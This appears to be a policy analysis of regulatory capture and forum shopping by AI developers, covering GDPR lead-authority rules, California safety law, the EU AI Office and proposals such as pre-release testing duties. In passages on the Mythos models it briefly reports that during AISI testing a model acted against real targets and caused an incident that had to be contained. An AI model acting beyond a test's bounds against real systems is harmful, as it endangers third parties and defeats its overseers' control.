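| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known technology executives |
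| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possibly delaying the work of standards bodies |

These figures count interviews in which a channel came up. They do not measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues caution that the results may not apply outside the US or after regulation takes effect.

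That last caution matters for stalling and forum shopping. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, and none thought companies were seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. But the US, UK and EU were not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI at the time, so companies had few proceedings to obstruct. OpenAI sent its letter to California a year and a half later. New interviews might produce a different ranking, especially if they included officials who have sent developers formal requests.

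One study gives little support to critics' fear that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material in public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. However, the study didn't cover private meetings, and a comment can be influential without citing much. Tran and colleagues also point to earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final US rules.

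### What counting press reports can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news articles instead of interviews. They developed a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technology and disregarding the law. Two members of the team separately read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. After settling their disagreements, they had 249 instances.

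The articles came from two very different samples. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from periods around four events: the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team had narrowed these down from more than 24,000 search results. The other 25 were a random selection from articles that the researchers had shared among themselves, a collection they had deliberately built around regulation and capture. (A summary on the team's website ties all 100 articles to the four events, but the study does so only for the Reuters reports.)

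The choice of articles strongly affected the counts. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. So neither set of percentages can be used to estimate how common these practices are.

Applying the labels also required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. One reader classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team then limited that label to explicit threats and dropped the example. This is a reasonable way to resolve disagreements, but another team might have reached a total well above or below 249.

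Some of the study's labels describe conduct that can also be innocent. One is "government adopting industry framing", which often appeared alongside the argument that regulation harms competitiveness. An official who makes that argument may have heard it from a lobbyist or may simply believe it. The study also treats complaints about inconsistent rules, which appeared in 7% of articles, as a narrative used to justify capture. But deadlines for reporting an AI incident do differ between California, New York and the EU, so such a complaint can be both self-serving and true.

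Press counts can still show which tactics and arguments reporters describe together, and the list of mechanisms can help an investigator decide which records to request. Neither can show whether a tactic changed a rule or harmed the public. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not establish a causal link between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes, but they conclude that the findings show the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence about outcomes, which the counts do not contain.

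The study covers the choice of regulator only briefly. Its list includes moving an organisation, its purchasing or its products to a jurisdiction with considerably weaker rules or enforcement. This falls under "elusion of law", the most frequent group apart from attempts to shape public debate. But the written results attribute that frequency mainly to companies disregarding or misinterpreting antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, and do not discuss choice of jurisdiction separately.

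News reports are also a poor place to look for it. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's establishment in February 2024, during the first period the study covers, but reporters at an AI summit are unlikely to write about a letter between a regulator and a company. Registers, correspondence and court files are much better sources.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

A developer can also influence regulation through work that looks protective. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that privacy and safety technologies can help a company avoid existing law or shape future law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users because only the sender and recipient can read a message. It also saves the company the cost of answering subpoenas for messages it cannot read.

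Yew and Judge's examples of shaping future law include AI evaluations. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the US government to focus on developing "nascent" ways of evaluating risk. Yew and Judge think this language presents the companies as the technical authorities and shifts attention from binding rules to voluntary commitments.

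AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* similarly interprets the 2024 testing agreements between the US government and the two companies as a sign that officials had accepted regulation led by industry expertise. It contrasts the agreements with much of the tech industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, so their argument identifies a possible channel of influence but does not establish capture. The companies may also have been right that the science was immature. If California had written a particular test into law in 2024, newer models could have made it obsolete within two years. An assessor can check whether a company that calls for patience later accepts binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the 2026 Illinois law, which will require independent audits. Their support is some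 evidence that their earlier argument about immature science was not just a pretext.

OpenAI's letter to California fits Yew and Judge's argument better, because it offered voluntary federal testing as a substitute for state duties that had little to do with testing.

### Objections to the charge of capture

Defenders of industry participation say that regulators cannot write sensible rules for technology they do not understand. Wei and colleagues largely agree, calling some participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives officials technical knowledge and a better view of what companies are doing. The political scientist Nolan McCarty goes further, arguing that in a complex field a regulator may have to rely on industry information and make decisions that favour the industry, even while pursuing the public interest. The public may still be better off than under a ban or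 no regulation. On this view, an assessor who finds a developer's wording in a regulation still has to ask whether the wording was bad.

Supporters of uniform rules see consistency as a public benefit because people in different places get the same protection. This view affects how an assessor states the public purpose. EU legislators chose to give cross-border cases to one lead authority, so transferring a case to that authority does not in itself depart from the GDPR's purpose. The assessor has to look at what the authority does with the case.

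Others think the greater danger is that AI companies will capture new safety rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its argument on the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the Baptists who supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from them. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers. The institute argues that large developers face intense competition, with five or six companies taking turns in the lead, so they have good reason to support costly rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. It prefers private governance through competing standards bodies and insurers.

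*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that AI companies may not be the only ones to pressure the regulator. Lawyers, media companies, universities and other established groups could try to use it against technology that threatens their income.

These warnings are reasonable, but they mostly concern motive and have to pass the same test. The three US state laws are unlikely to block small rivals because they have revenue thresholds. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the argument about barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Private governance can also be captured. Interviewees worried that auditors might not be independent of the companies they assess and that industry was overrepresented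 on standards bodies.

Accusing a regulator of capture can be a way to block regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, and give the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. They also cite a study in which accusations of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture on thin evidence often want to abolish the regulator instead of reforming it. An accuser's financial interest is a good reason to check the accusation, but it does not make it false.

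### Three cases

The table applies the test to OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, its proposal that California accept other safety frameworks, and Anthropic's reported refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

| Step | Irish establishment | California proposal | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public purpose | **Pass.** The GDPR protects personal data and gives cross-border cases to one lead authority | **Pass.** SB 53 requires safety information and incident reports from developers | **Partial.** AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, but no statute requires developers to take part |
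| Departure from it | **Open.** Italy lost its fine, but Ireland may still act | **Fail.** California did not grant the request | **Fail so far.** AISI missed a test, but no authority is known to have changed a rule or decision |
| Channel of influence | **Partial.** OpenAI's move changed the lead authority, but there is no evidence of improper influence on an official | **Pass.** OpenAI wrote to the governor | **Fail so far.** There is no evidence that Anthropic used access to bargain with the UK |
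| Other explanations | **Fail.** An ordinary business motive remains possible | **Not needed.** There is no outcome to explain | **Fail.** Security concerns and US pressure remain possible |
| Grade | Not shown | Ruled out for this proposal | Not shown |
| What would change it | An Irish refusal to examine the launch, together with OpenAI's internal reasons for the February 2024 date | Records linking OpenAI to a different change that weakened the bill | A letter offering access in return for softer rules or findings |

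Whether the Irish case counts as capture depends partly on the definition used. Wei and colleagues require influence on policymakers, and OpenAI may not have needed any, because the case moved to Ireland by law once the company had a real establishment there. Carpenter and Moss include a firm's choice of regulator among the possible forms of corrosive capture, so under their definition the move itself could be the means of capture, but they also require proof of intent and of harm to the public. If Ireland investigates the launch and reaches a reasoned decision, harm will be hard to show, even if OpenAI chose Ireland for its leniency. The most useful comparison would be between Ireland's findings and Italy's on the same facts.

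In the California case, OpenAI's letter is unusually good evidence of what the company wanted. It does not show that OpenAI expected the public to lose, since the company may have believed that national testing would protect people better. Because the effort did not end in capture, it is more accurate to call it an unsuccessful attempt to influence the law.

The removal of independent audits from SB 53 should be tested for capture separately. Capture is plausible because the change followed objections from the bill's opponents, but legislators may have had their own doubts about the cost or the supply of qualified auditors. Successive drafts, letters from opponents and records of meetings could show who asked for the change and why the legislature agreed.

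AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested earlier models before theirs. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly". One missed test is weak evidence of such a pattern, especially since AISI probably had access to Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

The other explanations for the refusal are also hard to dismiss. Anthropic may still have been worried about the summer's testing incident. The AI Security Institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only five weeks later. ITPro reported that Anthropic limited the model to approved partners in its Project Glasswing, which also suggests caution about who could use it. Preston Byrne, a US lawyer quoted by TNW, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but no public evidence connects this with Anthropic's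 decision.

The grade could change if the UK government changed its own conduct in response to the refusal. It might abandon a plan for compulsory testing, or AISI might agree to let developers approve its findings in exchange for access. Either would be a public authority's decision, which an assessor could compare with the purpose of the tests. Correspondence between Anthropic and the government could then show whether the company had asked for the change.

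## Choosing rules that leave less room for forum shopping

Legislators can justify changing a rule without proving regulatory capture if they show that the rule lets a company pick its regulator, withhold evidence or wait out a case, and that a better rule is available. But every alternative has drawbacks, and some would just give companies a different tactic.

| Rule | Tactic it blocks | Main cost | How it can fail |
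|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a regulator's authority early in a case | Changing regulator mid-case | Several authorities may pursue the same conduct | Authorities open thin cases just to keep them |
| One central enforcer | Choosing among national regulators | A single office to overload or pressure | If it does not act, nobody does |
| Several enforcers | Ending a matter by winning over one of them | Duplicate work and conflicting orders | Each waits for another to act |
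| Deadlines and shared files | Stalling before a decision; telling regulators different things | Hurried investigations | Missing a deadline has few consequences |
| Compulsory testing before release | Selective cooperation | Later releases, more staff, more security risk | The developer supplies the bare minimum |
| Deemed compliance only with equivalent, enforceable rules; federal floors | Swapping a legal duty for a promise | Less uniform rules | Officials misjudge what is equivalent |
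| Joint investigations and urgent orders | Exploiting a slow lead authority | Staff time | The lead declines to take part; the orders expire |

### When a regulator's authority becomes fixed

The Court of Rome reads the GDPR as allowing a case to move to a new lead authority until the day of the final decision. The French and Swedish authorities suggested earlier cut-offs when they asked the EDPB for its 2019 opinion, including the first contact with the company and the start of the formal procedure. Given the dates in OpenAI's case, the choice of cut-off determines the outcome.

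| Authority becomes fixed at | Date in the OpenAI case | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | November 2022 to March 2023 | Italy, for users in Italy |
| The first investigative step | March 2023 | Italy, for users in Italy |
| The opening of formal proceedings | 26 January 2024 | Italy, for users in Italy |
| The final decision | 2 November 2024 | Ireland |

If the date of the conduct determines which regulator handles a case, a company gains nothing by moving mid-case. But a dozen authorities could then spend years investigating the same product launch, and conduct that began before a move and continued after it would fall under two regulators. An authority would also have to classify the infringement before it knew whether it had jurisdiction.

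The opening of formal proceedings is much easier to establish, but an authority could open a weak case just to keep its claim over a company. Legislators could deal with this by ending the claim if the authority produces no draft decision within, say, 15 months. Italy would have met that limit, since it fined OpenAI just over nine months after opening formal proceedings. Relying on formal proceedings with such a deadline is probably the best of the four options, although it would still allow parallel cases about the same launch.

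Whichever date legislators choose, they should also state that a new lead authority can act on conduct from before the company had an EU establishment. One sentence would close the gap *Establish, Then Escape?* warns about, in which the old authority loses its power and the new one never gains any. The EU could have added it in 2025, when it passed new procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases, but those rules do not cover a company that gains its first EU establishment during a case.

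### One enforcer or several

The AI Act removed the choice of national regulator for general-purpose models by putting the AI Office in charge. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* describes a general trade-off in which central enforcement improves consistency but reduces sensitivity to national conditions. Central enforcement also leaves a company with only one regulator to win over.

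*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators who may make deals with the firm they supervise. To prevent such deals, a government has to reward a regulator for honesty at least as much as the regulator would gain from collusion. Laffont and Martimort show that splitting tasks and sources of information among several regulators can leave each with less discretion to abuse, and that competition between regulators can make collusion easier to prevent.

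In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer has two safety failures. Hiding both is worth €100 million to it, but hiding only one is worth €20 million, because the other would still lead to a recall. A single regulator that knows about both could sell its silence for up to €100 million. If two regulators each know about a different failure, and each expects the other to report, neither can sell its silence for more than €20 million. This protection disappears if the regulators make a joint deal, or if a minister who directs both makes the deal for them.

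The result is theoretical and concerns collusion, so it does not help with a regulator that is honest but short of staff. It also concerns regulators with different tasks, whereas the EU's data protection authorities all do the same job in different places. The argument for keeping several of these authorities is simpler. If twelve of them each have an independent 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is about 72%, and a single replacement would have to be more likely than that to act.

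Dividing authority can also leave every regulator waiting for another to act. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 315 EU-level bodies with 597 mandates to govern, implement or enforce 171 digital laws. It reports that the AI Office and the teams enforcing the EU's platform laws struggled to coordinate on deepfakes, even though all of them belong to the Commission. Divided authority also burdens companies, which may have to explain one product to several offices with different timetables.

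A second enforcer is most useful when it has its own law to apply. In 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business service. According to Wolters Kluwer Legal Blogs' *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access*, the European Commission showed no intention of prioritising the matter under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Italy's competition authority instead used ordinary competition law to open a procedure in November to suspend the new terms.

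The same authority had objected to Google's consent screens under consumer law. Google offered to rewrite them for Italian users and reserved the right to use the new version across Europe. National action like this can therefore improve a product in other countries too, though it can also leave users in one country better protected than their neighbours.

The AI Act could borrow from this. For example, legislators could let a national authority ask the AI Office to open a case against a model provider, and require the Office to give a reasoned answer within a fixed time. The Office would keep its exclusive enforcement power but would have to explain a decision not to act.

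### The AI Office's staff and exposure to pressure

The AI Office has grown quickly from a low base. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in early 2025, around 30 of them implementing the AI Act, while the UK's institute had more than 150. In the months before August 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is just over one safety employee for each of the 30-odd companies that received the office's first formal requests.

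Regulators need expertise as well as enough staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, then with just over 125 staff, had recruited well-regarded researchers but not yet a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. An office that lacks expertise has to rely on outside experts, and Zenner and Koomen warn that these experts may have undisclosed ties to the companies under scrutiny. Requiring them to disclose those ties would cost little and would not need a new institution.

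Political pressure is harder to fix. The GDPR requires national authorities to be independent, but no equivalent requirement applies to the Commission, which enforces digital law while also negotiating on trade and security. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats. They also write that in early 2026 its president personally directed the delay of a Google fine that officials had already prepared. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a US developer could benefit from this pressure without lobbying the office.

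The AI Office's record is more encouraging so far. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic within three months of gaining its powers, and the Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate both. But the office's willingness to enforce the rules won't really be tested until a fine or a restriction on a model coincides with a trade dispute.

Zenner and Koomen propose turning an existing EU agency into an independent digital enforcer during the 2028–2034 budget period. Because EU case law since 1958 has limited how much discretion such an agency can hold, they leave fully independent enforcement to a later treaty change. Legal independence alone would not be enough. Ireland's authority is legally independent, yet critics objected when the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a commissioner. Reformers should also check who is proposing a new regulator, since the members of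 CERRE, a think tank that wants a European digital agency, include companies that the agency would supervise.

### Deadlines and shared files

*Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) already sets time limits for most steps before a decision in cross-border GDPR cases.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The authority that receives a complaint passes it to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
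| The presumed lead confirms its competence or refers a dispute to the European Data Protection Board | 6 weeks |
| The authorities share new documents and findings | 1 week |
| The lead sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming its competence |
| The company replies to preliminary findings | 3 to 6 weeks, as the lead decides |
| The lead submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming its competence, plus up to 12 more in complex cases |
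| After objections, the lead revises the draft or refers the dispute to the Board | 3 months |

The regulation also makes some kinds of stalling harder. Authorities can limit the length of a company's submissions. A company that claims confidentiality still has to give the authority the full document, and has at most six weeks to justify each claim. If it doesn't justify a claim in time, the authority may treat the document as not confidential. The lead authority has to put its requests and the company's answers in a shared electronic file, so other authorities can notice if the company has told them something different, though they can't detect a false answer that it gives to everyone.

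The time limits may save only a modest amount of time overall. A complex complaint could still take about two and a half years to reach a draft, and objections and appeals come after that. Ireland's technology inquiries have taken a median of about three years from opening to decision. The limits should matter most for the slowest cases, such as the complaint against Meta that took seven years to reach a preliminary draft.

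A late decision remains valid. If a missed deadline cancelled the case, a company could escape by delaying until time ran out. A court can still consider the delay when a complainant argues that an authority has failed to handle a complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act can impose a temporary measure in its own country without proving urgency.

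Companies keep their right to appeal. A recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind courts, says challenges to procedural steps should preferably wait for the final decision. If Irish courts followed it, a company might not be able to challenge a preliminary draft in court the way Meta did in December 2025.

The new system also has drawbacks for regulators. An authority generally has four weeks to comment on the lead authority's summary. If no authority comments, they usually cannot object later that the investigation was too narrow. A small authority that is slow to read the file could therefore lose its best chance to widen a weak case.

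The rules also seem to leave a gap for inquiries that an authority opens on its own initiative. The 15-month period starts when the lead authority confirms its competence under a provision that deals only with complaints, so it is unclear when the period starts if nobody has complained. This could matter in cases like Ireland's inquiry into Grok.

The rules became law as Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which the EU published on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*). They apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The new investigation deadlines will not cover complaints lodged or inquiries opened before then.

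### Testing before release

A legal duty to submit frontier models for government testing would stop a developer from refusing, at least in the country that imposed it. The EU has not gone that far. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, said access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August 2026, Agence Europe reported.

Testing every model would require many more staff. Suppose ten developers each release five frontier models a year, and each test takes four people four weeks. That makes 800 person-weeks of work a year, or about 18 full-time testers, which is close to half of the AI Office's safety staff. If each test took three months, the office would need more testers than it has safety staff.

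Each additional tester is also another outsider who could leak or mishandle a dangerous model. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model acted against real targets, which shows that testing can itself create risk. A testing duty would therefore need security standards for the tester as well as the developer.

A duty to submit models for testing becomes a licensing requirement if developers may not release a model until the tester approves it. The tester would then be a more attractive target for lobbying, and a short-staffed office could block a safe product just by being slow. A better rule would require developers to submit the model a fixed time before release, perhaps 30 days, and let the release go ahead unless the regulator used a separate power to stop it. Developers might still give testers only the access listed in the law, so the law should specify whether testers can switch off safeguards.

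Testing could instead stay voluntary, with public records of access. Each institute would publish which version of a model it received, when access began, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the developer could edit the findings. For classified work, it could publish only the date. Such records would have made it much easier to compare how AISI and the US organisations were treated, though they would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

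Publication could backfire if developers favoured whichever institute disclosed the least, so AISI, CAISI and the AI Office would do best to agree on a common format. They could start publishing now, without legislation, and the records would help legislators decide whether refusals are common enough to justify a legal duty.

### Equivalent rules and federal floors

A state can avoid duplicate paperwork without giving up enforcement. California, New York and Illinois recognise only federal standards that are equivalent or stricter, and can still punish a developer that breaks the standard it chose, as Morrison Foerster explains. These conditions rule out the exchange OpenAI proposed to California in 2025.

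The state should also continue to receive the incident reports, since it cannot enforce a duty if it never learns of a breach. Its recognition of a standard should expire after a few years unless officials renew it, because a federal agency can leave a standard in place and stop checking whether anyone follows it.

Officials should check who wrote a standard before they accept it. The committee drafting the AI Act's technical standards draws most of its members from industry, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that civil society groups often lack the resources or awareness to take part. Industry members may know best what is technically possible, but someone who does not have to pay for compliance should review their proposals.

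When Congress does legislate, it is safer to set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, than a ceiling, which removes them even if the federal standard is weak. Under a floor, developers still have to follow several sets of rules. Courts may also struggle to decide whether a state law is "less protective" if it is stricter than the federal law on audits but looser on incident reports.

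Congress could standardise incident reporting without limiting what else states require. It could create one incident form, one deadline and one place to send the report, which would go to every state concerned. The single deadline would address developers' complaint about conflicting deadlines, and states could still require more audits or impose higher penalties.

### Joint investigations and urgent orders

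The GDPR already allows joint operations, in which staff from several authorities investigate together. A joint team helps a lead authority that lacks staff, and officials in other countries will already know the file if the case moves. Under the new procedural rules, an authority that disagrees with the lead can ask for a joint operation and must get an answer within a month, though the request may be refused.

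The Commission uses a similar arrangement under the Digital Markets Act. Wolters Kluwer Legal Blogs reports that the Commission has agreements on joint investigative teams with the Spanish, Dutch, Italian and Luxembourg competition authorities, which pay for their own staff. The Dutch authority joined an investigation of cloud services, a market it had already studied. The AI Office could use similar teams to borrow expertise, if access to a model remained secure. But small countries may not be able to spare staff, and a team drawn mainly from rich countries could reflect those countries' priorities.

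Urgent orders deal with harm that cannot wait for a full case. To keep one in force beyond three months, an authority has to ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision, and the new rules will require it to ask at least four weeks before the order expires. That would leave it about two months to build a case. Urgent orders are suitable for stopping a practice but not for punishing one, and an authority that used them routinely would undermine the single-regulator system and probably lose in court.

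### Why countries will not fully harmonise

These remedies work within one legal system. Congress can settle a conflict between California and New York, but no legislature can do the same for the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments compete with one another through their rules on AI, privacy and intellectual property, while companies try to turn that competition to their advantage. Governments and companies both have to weigh the risk that companies will exploit differences between countries' rules (Lancieri calls this regulatory arbitrage) and the risk that the market will fragment if every country insists on its own rules.

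Lancieri expects this to encourage harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests. Wider agreement is less likely because the stakes are high and countries' interests differ, and some countries may turn inward instead. The disputes over Mythos fit this account fairly well. The US government reportedly opposed giving Europeans wider access to the model, and British officials feared a protectionist shift.

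Common rules would not necessarily be good rules, since a company that influenced them would benefit in every country that adopted them. In the meantime, regulators can take smaller steps that don't require governments to agree on how strictly to regulate AI. They can agree on what counts as an incident, use the same format for access records, and tell one another when a developer refuses a test.

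### Twelve inquiries and a new subsidiary

Suppose a chatbot developer has no EU office and twelve national data protection authorities are investigating it, much as they are investigating DeepSeek. In December 2026 it announces a subsidiary in one of the twelve countries. One authority has a fine almost ready, three have opened formal proceedings, seven are still gathering facts, and the last is the host country's own authority.

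The announcement does not transfer any of the cases. Under the EDPB's 2019 opinion, competence changes only once the company has shown that its new establishment is real. All twelve authorities still have their full powers in their own countries, and stopping work that week would be the worst mistake they could make.

| Authority | What to do that week |
|---|---|
| All twelve | Send the company one joint request for evidence about the subsidiary. List each alleged infringement with its start and end dates |
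| The one with a fine almost ready | Issue the decision if the company has already had its full chance to reply. Otherwise keep to the reply period and prepare the file for transfer |
| The three with formal proceedings | Decide whether users need protection now and, if so, order it under ordinary powers |
| The seven still gathering facts | Divide up the technical questions, share the answers and keep every complaint open |
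| The host authority | Tell the company that it must prove its claim. Share a draft assessment with the other eleven before recognising anything |
| The AI Office | Check whether the model is on the EU market and, if it is, continue its own work. A new subsidiary does not change its powers |

In their joint request, the authorities should ask when the subsidiary will take over the service, who will decide how it uses personal data, and whether those people can have their decisions carried out. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) puts the burden of proof on the company and mentions records of data processing and the privacy policy as useful evidence. If the developer argues that the opinion does not cover a company with a single EU office, the authorities should rely on the requirements for any establishment, which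 are real activity through stable arrangements and data processing in the context of that activity.

The authority that has nearly finished its fine will be tempted to hurry. Its staff can reasonably work through the weekend, but it should not shorten the company's time to reply, because a court could annul the decision for that reason alone. The host authority should not delay recognition to help its colleague either, because a court might go by when the company proved that the establishment was real instead of the date on the letter.

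The three authorities with formal proceedings have a stronger reason to act quickly. For now, they can use their ordinary powers to order the company to stop a harmful practice. Once another authority takes the lead, they will generally be limited to urgent orders.

The host authority should also ask the company, in writing, whether it accepts the host's power over conduct from before the subsidiary existed. The company's answer cannot give the host a power it lacks in law, but if the company says no, the other eleven authorities will know that a transfer could end the parts of the case about that earlier conduct. One of the eleven should ask the Board that same week for an opinion on the general question. An opinion normally takes eight weeks and can take up to fourteen.

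If the authorities reject the company's claim, they should tell the subsidiary that the one-stop-shop does not apply and that each authority remains free to act. If they disagree among themselves, they can refer the matter to the Board. If they accept the claim, the eleven should send the host their complete files and offer staff for a joint investigation. They will still have the right to object to the host's draft. The new 15-month deadline will not apply to inquiries this old, so they should ask the host to commit in writing to a date for that draft.
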